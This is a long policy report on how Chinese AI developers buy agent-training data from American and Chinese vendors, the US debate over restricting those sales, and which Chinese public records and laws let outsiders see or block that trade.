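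Contractors are the largest group of potential witnesses, but most of them know little. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, called Katya because she feared retaliation if named, who joined a project with several hundred others. They wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and long lists of grading criteria. Mercor had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

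Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her whose AI she was training or why. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

Her next assignment was to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. These details narrow the list of possible customers but don't identify the buyer, since American and Chinese companies both have users in Southeast Asia. One contractor's account could support a claim about the kind of work but not about who paid for it. Comparing dozens of contractors' accounts might reveal more about the buyer.

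The messages and data behind the Mercor findings are more useful because they connect a buyer to a seller. Such material usually has to come from a company insider or a leak. Mercor had a large leak in 2026. 硅星人 reports that it amounted to four terabytes, that a class action followed, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written soon after the breach, discusses it as a threat to the American lead in specialized data. Stolen files of this kind could include customer records, but an analyst working lawfully may have to wait for a journalist or a court to make the relevant parts public.

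Chinese developers also recruit workers outside China without going through an American seller. For example, ByteDance's public Singapore notice for its "overseas expert ecosystem" shows that the company wants foreign experts, but does not show which tasks they will write.

### The dispute over restricting sales

At the end of August, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Forbes findings by accusing American companies of packaging "our best human expertise" for companies tied to China's military. His complaint was strengthened by the fact that some of the sellers also work for the American government. Surge had listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers, and Mercor had told its staff in late July that it had won a federal contract.

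McCaul wanted to make vendors choose, saying that a company that wants government business should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI. King paraphrases the demand more broadly, as a call to stop working for China altogether. Under the narrower version, a vendor could keep its federal contracts and still sell to any Chinese developer that the Pentagon has not listed. Neither version would restrict a vendor with no government work.

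Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond to the New York Post. The Chinese outlet 观察者网 replied with *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), complaining in the headline that American politicians cannot tolerate even 2 percent of revenue coming from China. The article presents the demand as an attempt to extend restrictions from chips to data and skilled people, and repeats Beijing's position that AI should not be the preserve of great powers. The 2 percent is Mercor's share alone. AfterQuery's $50 million is a much larger commitment relative to the company's value. Investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April, according to 硅谷101's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026), and at a reported $3.2 billion by September.

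In October another report warned that the sales endanger national security and American technological leadership, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall.

Dagher makes the most developed case for a ban, starting from the scarcity of the data. By one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market, and developers have trouble replacing them because checking the quality of expert work is harder than finding experts. Mercor, for example, had 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience spend five to ten days each building simulated companies for one set of tests. Making the data also takes computing power, which Chinese developers lack. Dagher concludes that every dataset sold to China saves Chinese developers labor and computing power.

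Dagher's legal proposal builds on an existing program. In 2024 President Biden declared foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data a national emergency, and the Justice Department then wrote rules that bar or restrict selling such data to China. The rules exclude data that does not relate to an individual, so they do not cover most training data. Dagher wants a new executive order and a rule on "covered AI development services", which would range from expert-written reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments. Direct sales to listed Chinese developers would be illegal. Vendors selling to other buyers would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data is for, and would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

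Dagher would regulate the service of building data for a customer but exempt open-source environments and public datasets, to avoid conflict with free-speech protections and with a law that stops the president from blocking trade in "informational materials". The standard packages that Forbes described are neither built for one customer nor open to the public, so a vendor could argue that the rule does not apply to them. According to Roko's Basilisk, they are the vendors' most profitable product, and Chinese developers are the most eager buyers. A workable rule would have to cover these packages explicitly.

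Dagher argues convincingly that data can be controlled, because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, and identifying them is easy compared with policing millions of chatbot users. Dagher also argues that the law behind the program could tempt some of the tens of thousands of contractors to report violations, since it pays informers 10 to 30 percent of penalties from a $300 million pool. This argument is weaker, because a contractor like Katya, who does not know the customer, has nothing to report. Salespeople and engineers are more likely informers.

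The vendors have mostly left others to defend the trade. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source AI, since only the two or three developers rich enough to build their own expert networks could survive them. Cai seems to reason that vendors need many customers to keep affordable datasets on the market. That may be true for AfterQuery, but Mercor could lose its Chinese customers with little financial harm. Even if reselling data to them cost Mercor nothing, the 2 percent of revenue they bring in would be about 6 percent of gross profit at its second-quarter margin of 33 percent.

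Scale AI abandoned a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its competitors kept selling to Chinese companies. One of them, Mercor, plans to open an office in Asia, which suggests that it expects the trade to grow and doubts that Washington will stop it.

### Whether a ban would close the view

This debate has overlooked that a ban could leave foreigners knowing less about what Chinese developers are training. If American companies stopped selling, the developers might order the same data from UniPat, Humanlaya and other domestic firms. The contracts, messages and staff would then all be in China, and foreign reporters would lose their best source on the training. McCaul, Cai, Dagher and Roko's Basilisk do not make this argument. Dagher discusses whether a ban could be enforced and how it would hurt Beijing, but not what information Washington would lose.

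The first step of the argument is only partly right. Chinese investors were already trying to create cheaper domestic rivals when Kourabi and Patel wrote in January, and a ban would give those firms new customers. But the firms are small. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts one firm's orders at $30 million, or 6 percent of what the six developers reportedly spend in America each year. Many Chinese suppliers also sell data of doubtful quality. In the short run, much of the demand would probably go to the developers' own researchers, their expert platforms and model-generated data. None of these requires a contract with a data company, so the work would be even harder to see than if a Chinese supplier did it.

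Some purchases would continue through intermediaries in other countries. Others would turn into direct hiring abroad, which leaves job advertisements.

The record only partly supports the second step, which assumes that outsiders now have a good view of the trade. Reporters and analysts have connected a named seller, buyer and type of product in one well-supported case and two weaker ones, out of a trade that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their findings also came late. Scale AI was discussing a deal with ByteDance in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge's environments had gone into models released in 2025, but Forbes estimated the value of the trade only in August 2026. Anyone who relied on the press would have learned of most purchases after the resulting models were on sale.

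Some evidence would still emerge under a ban, because investigations and prosecutions produce documents and rewards encourage insiders to come forward. But most of that information would go to officials, and researchers and journalists would have to wait for a case to reach court. Vendors who now meet Chinese buyers openly at conferences would also have a strong reason to hide any dealings that continued.

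A ban would therefore cause a real but modest loss of evidence, which on its own is a poor reason to let the sales continue. It is a better reason to require disclosure. If vendors had to report the buyer, subject and value of each foreign order to the government, officials would see far more than reporters have found so far, whether or not Congress or the president later restricted the trade. Dagher's proposal would require vendors to ask who their customers are and what the data is for, but not to pass on the answers.

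## What public sources in China reveal about data purchases

If American companies stopped selling agent-training data to China, outside analysts would have to track the trade through job postings, government lists and tenders, company accounts and the business press in China, along with reports by foreign visitors. These sources clearly show that the main developers are training agents, and occasionally show a subject on which somebody wants data. None has yet linked a named developer and a named Chinese seller to an order for agent-training data.

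### Job postings

Job postings often reveal what a company is working on. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) uses a snapshot that researchers at Epoch AI took on 23 June 2026 of the careers sites of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It was published a day later, and very few other public sources on these companies are as recent.

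The postings were most informative about computing. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, so it evidently still ran models on Nvidia hardware. In another posting, it preferred applicants who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Moonshot was hiring people to procure cloud computing and data centers. DeepSeek wanted an engineer for its "agent harness", the software that connects a model to its tools. Even on chips, the researchers could identify the types in use but not the quantities.

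The analysts report no job postings for buying data or building environments to train models. This is weak evidence that no such postings existed, because they were looking at chips, products, locations and applicants' experience. Their table of product areas has eight headings, from coding agents to wearable devices, and none for data. Moonshot's postings for buyers of computing power show that purchasing jobs do appear on public careers pages, so it would be worth searching the same pages for data buyers. A data seller interviewed by 硅星人 said that DeepSeek has a dedicated post for data purchasing. DeepSeek had only 47 postings on the day of the snapshot, which someone who read Chinese could have checked in an afternoon, though the job would not have been listed if it was already filled.

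Job postings probably reveal in-house work more readily than purchases. A developer that builds its own environments has to recruit many engineers, most of them publicly, while one that buys environments needs only a few people to choose sellers and sign contracts, and can reassign existing staff. Sellers also have to recruit, and their notices can be more explicit. TalentsAI's December notice for finance specialists mentions rubrics but does not name the developers that will use them.

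The snapshot also missed MiniMax's coding program, which the company describes to its shareholders. Wu, Denain and Ho found no MiniMax posting for coding or coding agents, though all five other developers had at least one. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), MiniMax describes M2, its October 2025 language model, as built around coding, tool use and deep search. M2's successor, M2.5, set a record in February 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Epoch AI warns in the newsletter edition of the study that a company with no posting in a field may already have a team there. That is clearly the explanation for MiniMax, one of the most active companies in coding.

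A single snapshot of job notices also can't show change. Companies take notices down once they have hired someone, so an analyst would have to save the pages every week or two to see when a developer began looking for data staff. This takes little effort, and the notice might appear months before the first data order.

### Government lists and tenders

The city of Beijing publishes lists of datasets that organizations want, which can show demand before any purchase. The third list of 2026, from June, has 65 entries. Each gives the data wanted, its use, its main contents and the required quality. The city leaves out who wants the data, what they would pay and when they need it.

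| Heading on the list | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World models and robots | 16 | Garment workers' hand movements at each stage of sewing |
| Smart manufacturing | 8 | Ship inspection reports with the rules that apply |
| New-generation information technology | 2 | Schedules for building sites |
| Medicine and health | 19 | CT scans with the radiologist's report |
| Aerospace technology | 3 | Satellite images of wildfires |
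| Energy and materials | 5 | Records of attacks on computer networks |
| AI-generated media | 12 | Film clips of fights in which the blows really land |

Only the entry on building sites is about training an agent. The organization behind it wants post-training data for a model that drafts a construction project's master schedule, warns of delays and adjusts the plan. The data consists of work steps, their required order and the division of the site into sections. Experts label it, and team leaders check samples. There is no mention of a simulated planning system or a verifier, so the model would learn from labeled examples rather than by practicing on a copy of the software. The organization is probably a construction or software company, since general AI developers have little reason to start with building schedules.

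An entry for difficult science questions looks more like the work of a leading developer. The buyer wants text-only, university-level problems for training a model in long chains of reasoning. At least half must be in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. The supplier must test the questions on a model the buyer chooses, and that model may get no more than 45 percent right. Developers who buy agent tasks set similar limits. Because a program can check the answers, the set would suit reinforcement learning, although the model would not have to use any software.

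Whoever wrote that entry is training a language model or supplying someone who is. Too many companies in Beijing fit that description to identify the buyer. Friday Harbor lists Baidu, ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou, Z.ai and Moonshot among the city's AI companies, along with two established sellers of training data, Speechocean and Datatang. A data company could have asked for the questions to resell them.

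The city listed the five entries on network attacks under energy and materials, apparently by mistake, so they are easy to miss. The requested data consists of internet addresses, web requests, file fingerprints, account names and similar records, with no processing required. The stated uses are detecting attacks, tracing them to their source and automating the response. These records show what an attack looks like to a defender, but a model learning to attack would need a network to practice on. An analyst worried about AI systems that break into networks would still want to know who requested them.

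Some entries may not express demand. One is for recordings from a particular model of robot arm, but it describes them as recorded by "party B", the usual contract term for the supplier, on its own equipment. This reads like a supplier describing data it already has. Another, on photographs of patients' tongues for traditional Chinese medicine, ends one column with "这样能行么" ("will this do?"). Somebody at the organization presumably wrote that to a colleague, and city officials published it unedited. The lists are therefore close to what organizations submitted, which is useful to analysts, but nobody seems to have checked whether each entry had a real buyer.

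Chinese government bodies have to publish their larger purchases in public tenders, with the buyer, the winner and the price. Private companies, including most of the leading AI developers, don't have to publish theirs, and they usually appear in tenders as sellers. ByteDance's cloud business, for example, appeared in the tender for Yuhang district's labeling platform because it won the contract. If ByteDance had ordered agent tasks of the same value for itself, it would not have had to publish anything. Tenders could be more useful for following state buyers such as the new China National Data Group, if it starts to buy labeling.

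Lists of subsidized projects mostly name sellers. Guizhou's awards in January, for example, identified labeling companies but not their customers.

### Company accounts

Z.ai's parent company, Knowledge Atlas, went public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and MiniMax did so the next day. Alibaba and Tencent have long been listed, but they are so large that a data order would not be visible in their accounts. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and publish no comparable reports.

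MiniMax gives investors much more detail about its income than about its data purchases. In the draft prospectus it filed before its listing, the company breaks revenue down by product and method of payment. Its agent app, for example, brought in $756,000 in the first nine months of 2025, including $552,000 from subscriptions. In the annual report's management review, the company gives one total for research and development spending in 2025, $252.8 million, up from $189.0 million the year before. Management attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training models and does not mention data.

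That total still sets an upper limit on MiniMax's data purchases. Forbes estimates that six Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American data companies, an average of $83 million each. That average would have been a third of MiniMax's entire research budget in 2025. If MiniMax is one of the six, it almost certainly spends much less than the average, and the large companies much more. But a single order would be too small to detect in the total. At the prices in the Chinese press, 10,000 trajectories would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or 0.6 to 1.8 percent of MiniMax's research spending. That is also two to six times what the agent app earned in those nine months.

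MiniMax's clearest reference to buying data is about its earliest days. It told the stock exchange that its activity at the start of 2022 included "procuring technical services from vendors regarding data processing". The purchases were small, since MiniMax had just over ten research staff and spent a little more than $80,000 on research that January. The passage does not name the vendors or describe the processing. The data was very unlikely to be for training agents, because MiniMax did not launch its first text model until April 2022.

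Hong Kong's listing rules require a company to report what share of its purchases goes to its largest supplier and to its five largest combined, but the company does not have to name them. Contracts with connected parties, such as major shareholders, are an exception. Because Alibaba is a shareholder in MiniMax, investors can read that MiniMax has used Alibaba's cloud since 2022 and has an agreement that runs until the end of 2028. A seller of agent tasks would be named if it had a similar connection with the developer. Other sellers would go unnamed and would probably be too small to be among the five largest suppliers, most of which are likely to be providers of computing power.

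The accounts are also published late. MiniMax released its report for 2025 on 22 April 2026, so a purchase made in January 2025 would have become public, as part of a total, almost 16 months later. By then, M2 and M2.5 had both been on sale for some time. The prospectus covered future spending, but only in broad terms. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that the company expected to raise about $490 million and to spend around 90 percent of it on research and development over five years. That is roughly $88 million a year for a category that could cover chips, salaries and data.

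Analysts can also study the trade through the filings of listed companies that sell data. Speechocean, which supplies several of the big developers, reports its revenue every quarter. Chinese rules, much like Hong Kong's, require a listed company to disclose its five largest customers' combined share of sales but not their names. A sudden jump in that share would suggest that one customer had placed a big order, but the order could as easily be for speech recordings in a new language as for agent-training data. The Chinese firms best known for agent-training data, including UniPat and Humanlaya, are startups that have not gone public, so company filings cover the older part of the trade much better than this newer part, which analysts would most like to see.

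Disclosure may improve if more developers go public in mainland China. Five months after its Hong Kong listing, Knowledge Atlas (Z.ai) was seeking 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) from a second listing in Shanghai, according to Bamboo Works' *Unsated by Hong Kong listing, Knowledge Atlas seeks more funds in Shanghai*. MiniMax's board has approved a preliminary proposal for a Shanghai listing, as Lin reports in *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*. The Star Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, publishes its written questions to applicants along with their answers. Regulators often use these exchanges to press a company on its suppliers and costs, so it would be normal for them to ask what Z.ai or MiniMax pays for training data, and to whom. The answer might be the first official figure for any Chinese developer, even if the company masked its suppliers'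 names.

### Reporters and their unnamed insiders

Chinese business reporters have found most of what outsiders know about domestic data sellers, prices and buying habits, mainly by talking to people who do not want to be named. An employee who discusses a developer's suppliers could lose a job, and a seller could lose a customer, but their anonymity leaves readers with little they can check.

Much of the comparison of the developers' buying habits comes from one seller, and readers can't tell whether that person has ever met anyone from Moonshot's data team. When one outlet reprints another's claims, as Z Finance did with 硅星人's prices, the claims can also look better supported than they are.

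Unnamed sources can also exaggerate something true. The insider quoted by 硅星人 counted far more of DeepSeek's researchers as doing data work than its founder, Liang Wenfeng, did. Without Liang's count, readers could not tell that the insider's might be too high. Forbes and ChinaTalk had stronger evidence for their main finding because they could draw on messages and data, while the Chinese articles on domestic sales rely mostly on conversations.

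Former employees may be able to fill gaps in public information about data purchases. The podcast Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* features Zhang Chi, a researcher at ByteDance's Seed team from 2025 to 2026 and now an assistant professor at Peking University. He talks under his own name about the shortcuts Chinese developers take to catch up. Listeners know what his job was and when he held it, and another journalist could ask him follow-up questions. But a researcher who trained models may never have seen a purchase order, so former staff of data or purchasing departments would be better sources.

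The press also reports purchases sooner than company accounts do, but still with a delay. 硅星人's November article covers buying that grew during 2026, so some of the purchases were already months old when it came out.

### What visitors heard

In the last week of April 2026, a small group of foreigners toured AI developers in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. The group included Nathan Lambert and Matt White, a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. White (2026) is blunter than Lambert, writing in *Eight Days in China* that "there is no data economy." He writes that developers take most of their pre-training data from the public web and add their own material and some distillation, and that all of them train with their own environments.

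Lambert, who had traveled with White, took the milder view in Interconnects that China had a data industry but a relatively poor one. If White were right, there would be almost no purchases for analysts to follow. By Lambert's account, developers had tried some sellers, or at least looked at their data, and were often dissatisfied. White was writing mainly about pre-training data, which may explain part of the difference. UniPat had also been in business for several months by then, so White's stronger claim was at best out of date.

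Two more accounts seem to confirm the picture but probably add little. Interconnected (2026), a blog with a name similar to that of Lambert's, covers a trip from 26 April to 4 May that included formal meetings, lunches and quick conversations in hotel lobbies. It estimates that the group spoke with researchers from about 85 percent of the leading developers. The dates and several stops match White's. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes visits in the same three cities and cites Lambert. At least three of these four accounts, and perhaps all of them, appear to draw on the same meetings. Comparing them helps show differences of emphasis, but they should count as roughly one source.

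The hosts were open about some awkward subjects. Lingua Sinica's writer met technicians who built their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Lambert heard the same, although Claude is nominally banned in China. People who would admit that to a group of Americans may have been equally frank about data. But a comment under Lambert's article gives reason for doubt. The commenter, who claims to work at one of the companies, disputes his finding that Chinese developers get on well with one another, and suggests he may have missed the rivalry because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". Buying data from an American company while American politicians are looking for reasons to stop such sales would be at least as awkward to discuss as that rivalry.

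What visitors learn also depends heavily on whom they meet and what they ask. White, who works on open-source software, spent time with an engineer who does the same. He learned that Z.ai's chips were roughly 80 percent Nvidia and 20 percent Huawei, and that one of its engineers has a month before each release to prepare the software that runs the model. He learned nothing as exact about data. Lambert found that many researchers regard data sellers as somebody else's business, which makes them the wrong people to ask. A visitor who wanted to know about purchases would have to meet the head of a data department. Those departments became much easier to identify after ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reorganized theirs in August and September.

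*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) was written for the Asia Society, an American organization. Three of its four authors had attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where they heard a lot about data, and speakers at the industry sessions kept returning to high-quality datasets. One company described free access to the records of some 300 million patients a year. Co-author Ran Guo visited a "trusted data space", where companies can build models from one another's data without seeing the originals. It looked like an ordinary computer room, and the main difficulty was that companies did not want to put their best data in it.

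None of this concerned buying tasks or environments for agents. The official program of a Chinese conference follows state policy, which on data is mostly about hospitals, factories and public records. Graylin also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on conversations with executives. Heads of AI companies told him that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models openly. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Graylin suggests that the executives may not have been told, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the plan may have been narrower than it sounded. The executives may also have known and preferred not to say, a simpler explanation that he does not mention.

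### What the sources show together about MiniMax

MiniMax is a good test case because it has published more than most of its rivals, and reporters, visitors and Epoch AI have all looked at it.

| Date | Who provides the evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | MiniMax, draft prospectus | The company pays outside vendors for data processing |
| October 2025 | MiniMax, draft prospectus | It launches M2, designed for coding and agent tasks |
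| April 2026 | MiniMax, annual report | Research spending rises by a third, mainly because of cloud services |
| April 2026 | White, after lunch with the founders | The company is betting on multimedia and agents; all developers use their own environments |
| June 2026 | Wu, Denain and Ho | It has no public posting for coding agents, and 16 postings in San Francisco |
| November 2026 | A data seller, in 硅星人 | It has only recently begun to set up a process for buying data |

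An analyst could be certain from this that MiniMax trains agents, and could have known it from the day M2 came out. In its annual report, MiniMax describes the work in its own words, which corrects the impression the job postings might have given.

It is much less clear whether MiniMax bought any of the data. The seller's remark suggests that it did not buy regularly before the second half of 2026, as does White's statement about developers' own environments. Both are weak evidence, because the seller may not have had MiniMax as a customer and White was generalizing about every company on the tour. They are also consistent with the purchases of 2022, since a startup can pay a vendor to clean some text without having a purchasing department. MiniMax could easily have placed several orders the size of the 10,000 trajectories considered above without contradicting either account.

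MiniMax also had a possible internal source of trajectories. Its management reports that AI agents, which it calls "agent interns", help nearly 90 percent of its employees with software development, data analysis, recruitment, sales and other work. Records of that work would show agents handling real office tasks, and employees could judge the results. MiniMax calls itself a testing ground for such agents but does not say that it trains models on the records. If it does, it may have had less need to buy trajectories.

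The sources are more useful for suggesting where to look next. The San Francisco postings are more likely explained by local customers than by the several American data companies with offices there, since MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and most of its openings in sales and marketing were for marketing. Copula Lab is a better lead. Former MiniMax employees founded it, and personal connections count for a lot in this trade, so it would be an obvious choice if MiniMax has started to buy data. This is only a guess, and an analyst would need a job notice, a customer list or a former employee of either company to support it.

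An order MiniMax placed this autumn would be counted in its 2026 accounts. Hong Kong companies have four months after year-end to publish annual reports, so the figure that includes the order should appear by the end of April 2027.

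## Laws and business practices that keep purchases out of foreign view

Chinese regulators can ask an AI developer where its training data came from. A foreign analyst who asks a supplier the same question risks breaking Chinese laws on espionage, surveys or supply chains, and would probably get no answer because the contract is confidential. American suppliers also keep their customers' names confidential, so Chinese law accounts for only part of the secrecy.

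### What Chinese officials can find out

Since 15 August 2023, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to answer regulators' questions about their training data. Under Article 19, a company under inspection must explain the data's "source, scale, type, labeling rules" (as translated in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights laws) and how its algorithms work. A full answer about the source would name the seller of any purchased dataset.

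Article 2 limits this power by exempting AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a developer could train an agent for months before the duty applied. Inspectors also have to request the information, and Article 19 requires them to keep commercial secrets confidential.

The public sees only lists of registered services, which show that a product exists but not what its developer bought to train it. *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 346 generative AI services on the national list by the end of March 2025. A separate list of synthetic-media algorithms gives each company's name, its product and the product's main use.

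A national standard on labeling security calls for much more detailed records, which stay with the companies. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the final version, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), on 25 April, and it took effect that November. It is a recommended standard (GB/T). Under it, organizations that run labeling work should log platform activity in enough detail to trace how they handled the data. They should also record who received which tasks and, for each correction, the original labeler, the person who made the change, both versions and the time of each.

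Buyers can use the standard to check a delivery, and outside assessors can use it to evaluate a labeling company. It does not require anyone to file or publish the records. The required entries are mostly about the workers, so an inspector who read the logs might still need the contract to learn who ordered the data.

The standard also fits agent-training data poorly. Its examples of labeling work cover text, images, audio, video, 3D scenes and time series, but not simulated workplaces or programs that grade an agent's work. A company that sells training environments could reasonably conclude that most of the standard does not apply to it.

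Even the rules can be hard for foreigners to get. In October 2025, six months after the final text was released, CSET translated the earlier draft, SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), and noted that it had not seen a public copy of the final text. The news service MLex has a copy. The final version differs from the draft on important points. The draft called for at least 30 percent of the labeled data for fine-tuning to be about safety, which in China includes political content, while the final version recommends at least 3 percent of all labeled data. The final version also omits the draft's preference for Chinese-made labeling platforms.

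Officials also follow the industry as a whole. In the 2024 Opinions, the NDRC and three other government bodies ordered "dynamic monitoring" of labeling through a public service platform, which is supposed to match buyers with sellers and manage risks. The Opinions do not specify what to monitor, and the published results are national or city totals. If the matching works, whoever runs the platform will know which companies want which data. Guizhou's officials already read the labeling contracts of the companies they subsidize.

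The government could therefore build a fairly good picture of purchases from Chinese suppliers, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. For data bought from American companies, it would rely mainly on what developers told inspectors under Article 19.

### The risk of asking

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law on 26 April 2023, with effect from 1 July. Article 4 of the revised law extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing other documents, data or materials that bear on national security and interests. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin (NCSC 2023) that the law leaves these terms undefined and could create legal risks for foreign companies, journalists and researchers.

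The revision of China's Counter-Espionage Law changed less than it appeared to, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law*. Courts could already punish someone for passing on material not marked as classified if the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. A data company's salesperson still can't know in advance how an official would classify a customer list, which is ordinary business information but names companies the government considers strategically important.

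The best-known cases began before the revision took effect. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, a New York corporate investigations firm, and detained five employees, according to Fortune's *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (2025). They also targeted the consultancy Bain and the expert network Capvision, which arranges paid conversations with industry insiders. State media called the Capvision raid part of an anti-espionage campaign against consulting firms. A foreign analyst who wanted to talk to a developer's former data buyer would normally have gone to a firm like Capvision.

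The National Bureau of Statistics later fined Mintz $1.5 million for conducting "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval, according to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*. NPR (2025) noted that it is unclear which statistics the bureau meant. A rule this vague might also apply to a foreign researcher who surveyed fifty Chinese data companies about their customers. China released the five employees, all Chinese nationals, in March 2025. By then Mintz had closed its Beijing and Hong Kong offices.

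The newest restriction on supply-chain research is Order 834, which China's cabinet issued on 31 March 2026 with immediate effect. Article 13 bans surveys and other collection of supply-chain information in China that violate existing laws or state rules. The law firm CMS concludes in *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* that the article adds no new prohibition, but that its broad wording might reach even routine supplier audits. Another law firm, White & Case, expects in *China issues new supply chain security regulations* that officials will concentrate on activities they see as harming China's interests and leave legitimate commercial checks alone. Sidley (2026) still advises companies to review any transfer of supply-chain information out of China.

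These assurances are for companies checking their own suppliers. An analyst working out which data company serves which AI developer is mapping a supply chain, and may be doing so to help Washington decide what to restrict. *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that officials can now ask why someone is collecting information and for whom. If so, research into data purchases would be among the riskier kinds. But the law firms' reading fits the text better, since Article 13 applies only where the collection is already unlawful. None of these accounts describes a case about AI training data.

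Under Order 835, a companion to Order 834, the Chinese government can also forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign legal measures it considers improper. It did so in May, when it told Chinese entities not to cooperate with a European Commission investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, already bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without approval. If Washington adopted Dagher's proposal to make American vendors check who their customers are, the Chinese government might order a Chinese buyer not to reply.

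The same laws may steer some orders toward Chinese suppliers. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a policy paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes that Chinese developers can face rules requiring them to use data processed in mainland China. Alibaba's reported purchase from Mercor suggests such rules have exceptions or mainly affect Chinese data sent abroad for labeling. Hovde also notes that several American companies run labeling operations inside China for Chinese customers. American officials could question the parent companies, but Chinese law would govern the records held in China.

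### Records that foreigners can't open

In 2022 and 2023, several Chinese databases cut off some or all access from abroad. Qichacha and TianYanCha, which collect company registrations, stopped serving overseas users, and the financial data provider Wind closed its registry section to them. More than ten overseas customers told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use Wind's other data. The academic database CNKI restricted foreign access to dissertations, conference papers and legal and statistical data from 1 April 2023, according to the Reuters article *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found that the government had required data providers to limit foreign access.

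The government later relaxed some of these restrictions. Shen's *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* reports that Qichacha passed an official security assessment and won approval for a platform for overseas users. Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for investigators, describes a database that shows anyone a company's name and registration number but requires a Chinese mobile number to see its shareholders. Foreigners have difficulty getting these numbers because phone companies tie them to identity documents.

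Company records would not show a data order, but they could show that an AI developer owned part of a data company, or that the two had the same director. According to Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025*, a guide for investigators and lawyers, Chinese companies must disclose their shareholders, while companies in Delaware, New York and California need not. Chinese companies may keep their finances private, and most do.

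The loss of court records is probably more serious. If a labeling company sued an AI developer over an unpaid bill, the judgment would normally name both sides and explain the dispute. By Chambers' count, Chinese courts published about 23 million judgments in 2020 but only 5.7 million in 2024. Since 2022 they have also removed the names of people and companies from most published judgments. Judgments from before 2022 still had names when the Chambers guide came out in May 2025, but the trade in agent-training data began later. An analyst might therefore find a dispute over agent tasks but be unable to identify the parties. Chambers expects that certain licensed services will still be able to search by name for purposes such as due diligence.

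In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10 percent of all sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors, and Brussee attributes most of the other failures to slow or badly connected networks. Deliberate blocking was concentrated among certain provinces and cities, the levels of government that publish labeling subsidies and dataset lists. An analyst who finds no tender on a city's site may have been unable to load the right page.

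Brussee found no single national blocking policy. Local officials were responding to pressure from above over cybersecurity, a term that Chinese officials use broadly enough to include foreign research on public information. In 2022 the cabinet told government offices to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", in which someone combines harmless documents into something sensitive. Analysts combine documents in this way when they try to infer a purchase from job notices, subsidy lists and company records.

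### Limits on travel

Chinese AI staff have also become harder to meet abroad. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the requirement as an informal exit ban without judicial review and predicts that it will be hard to enforce as it spreads from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

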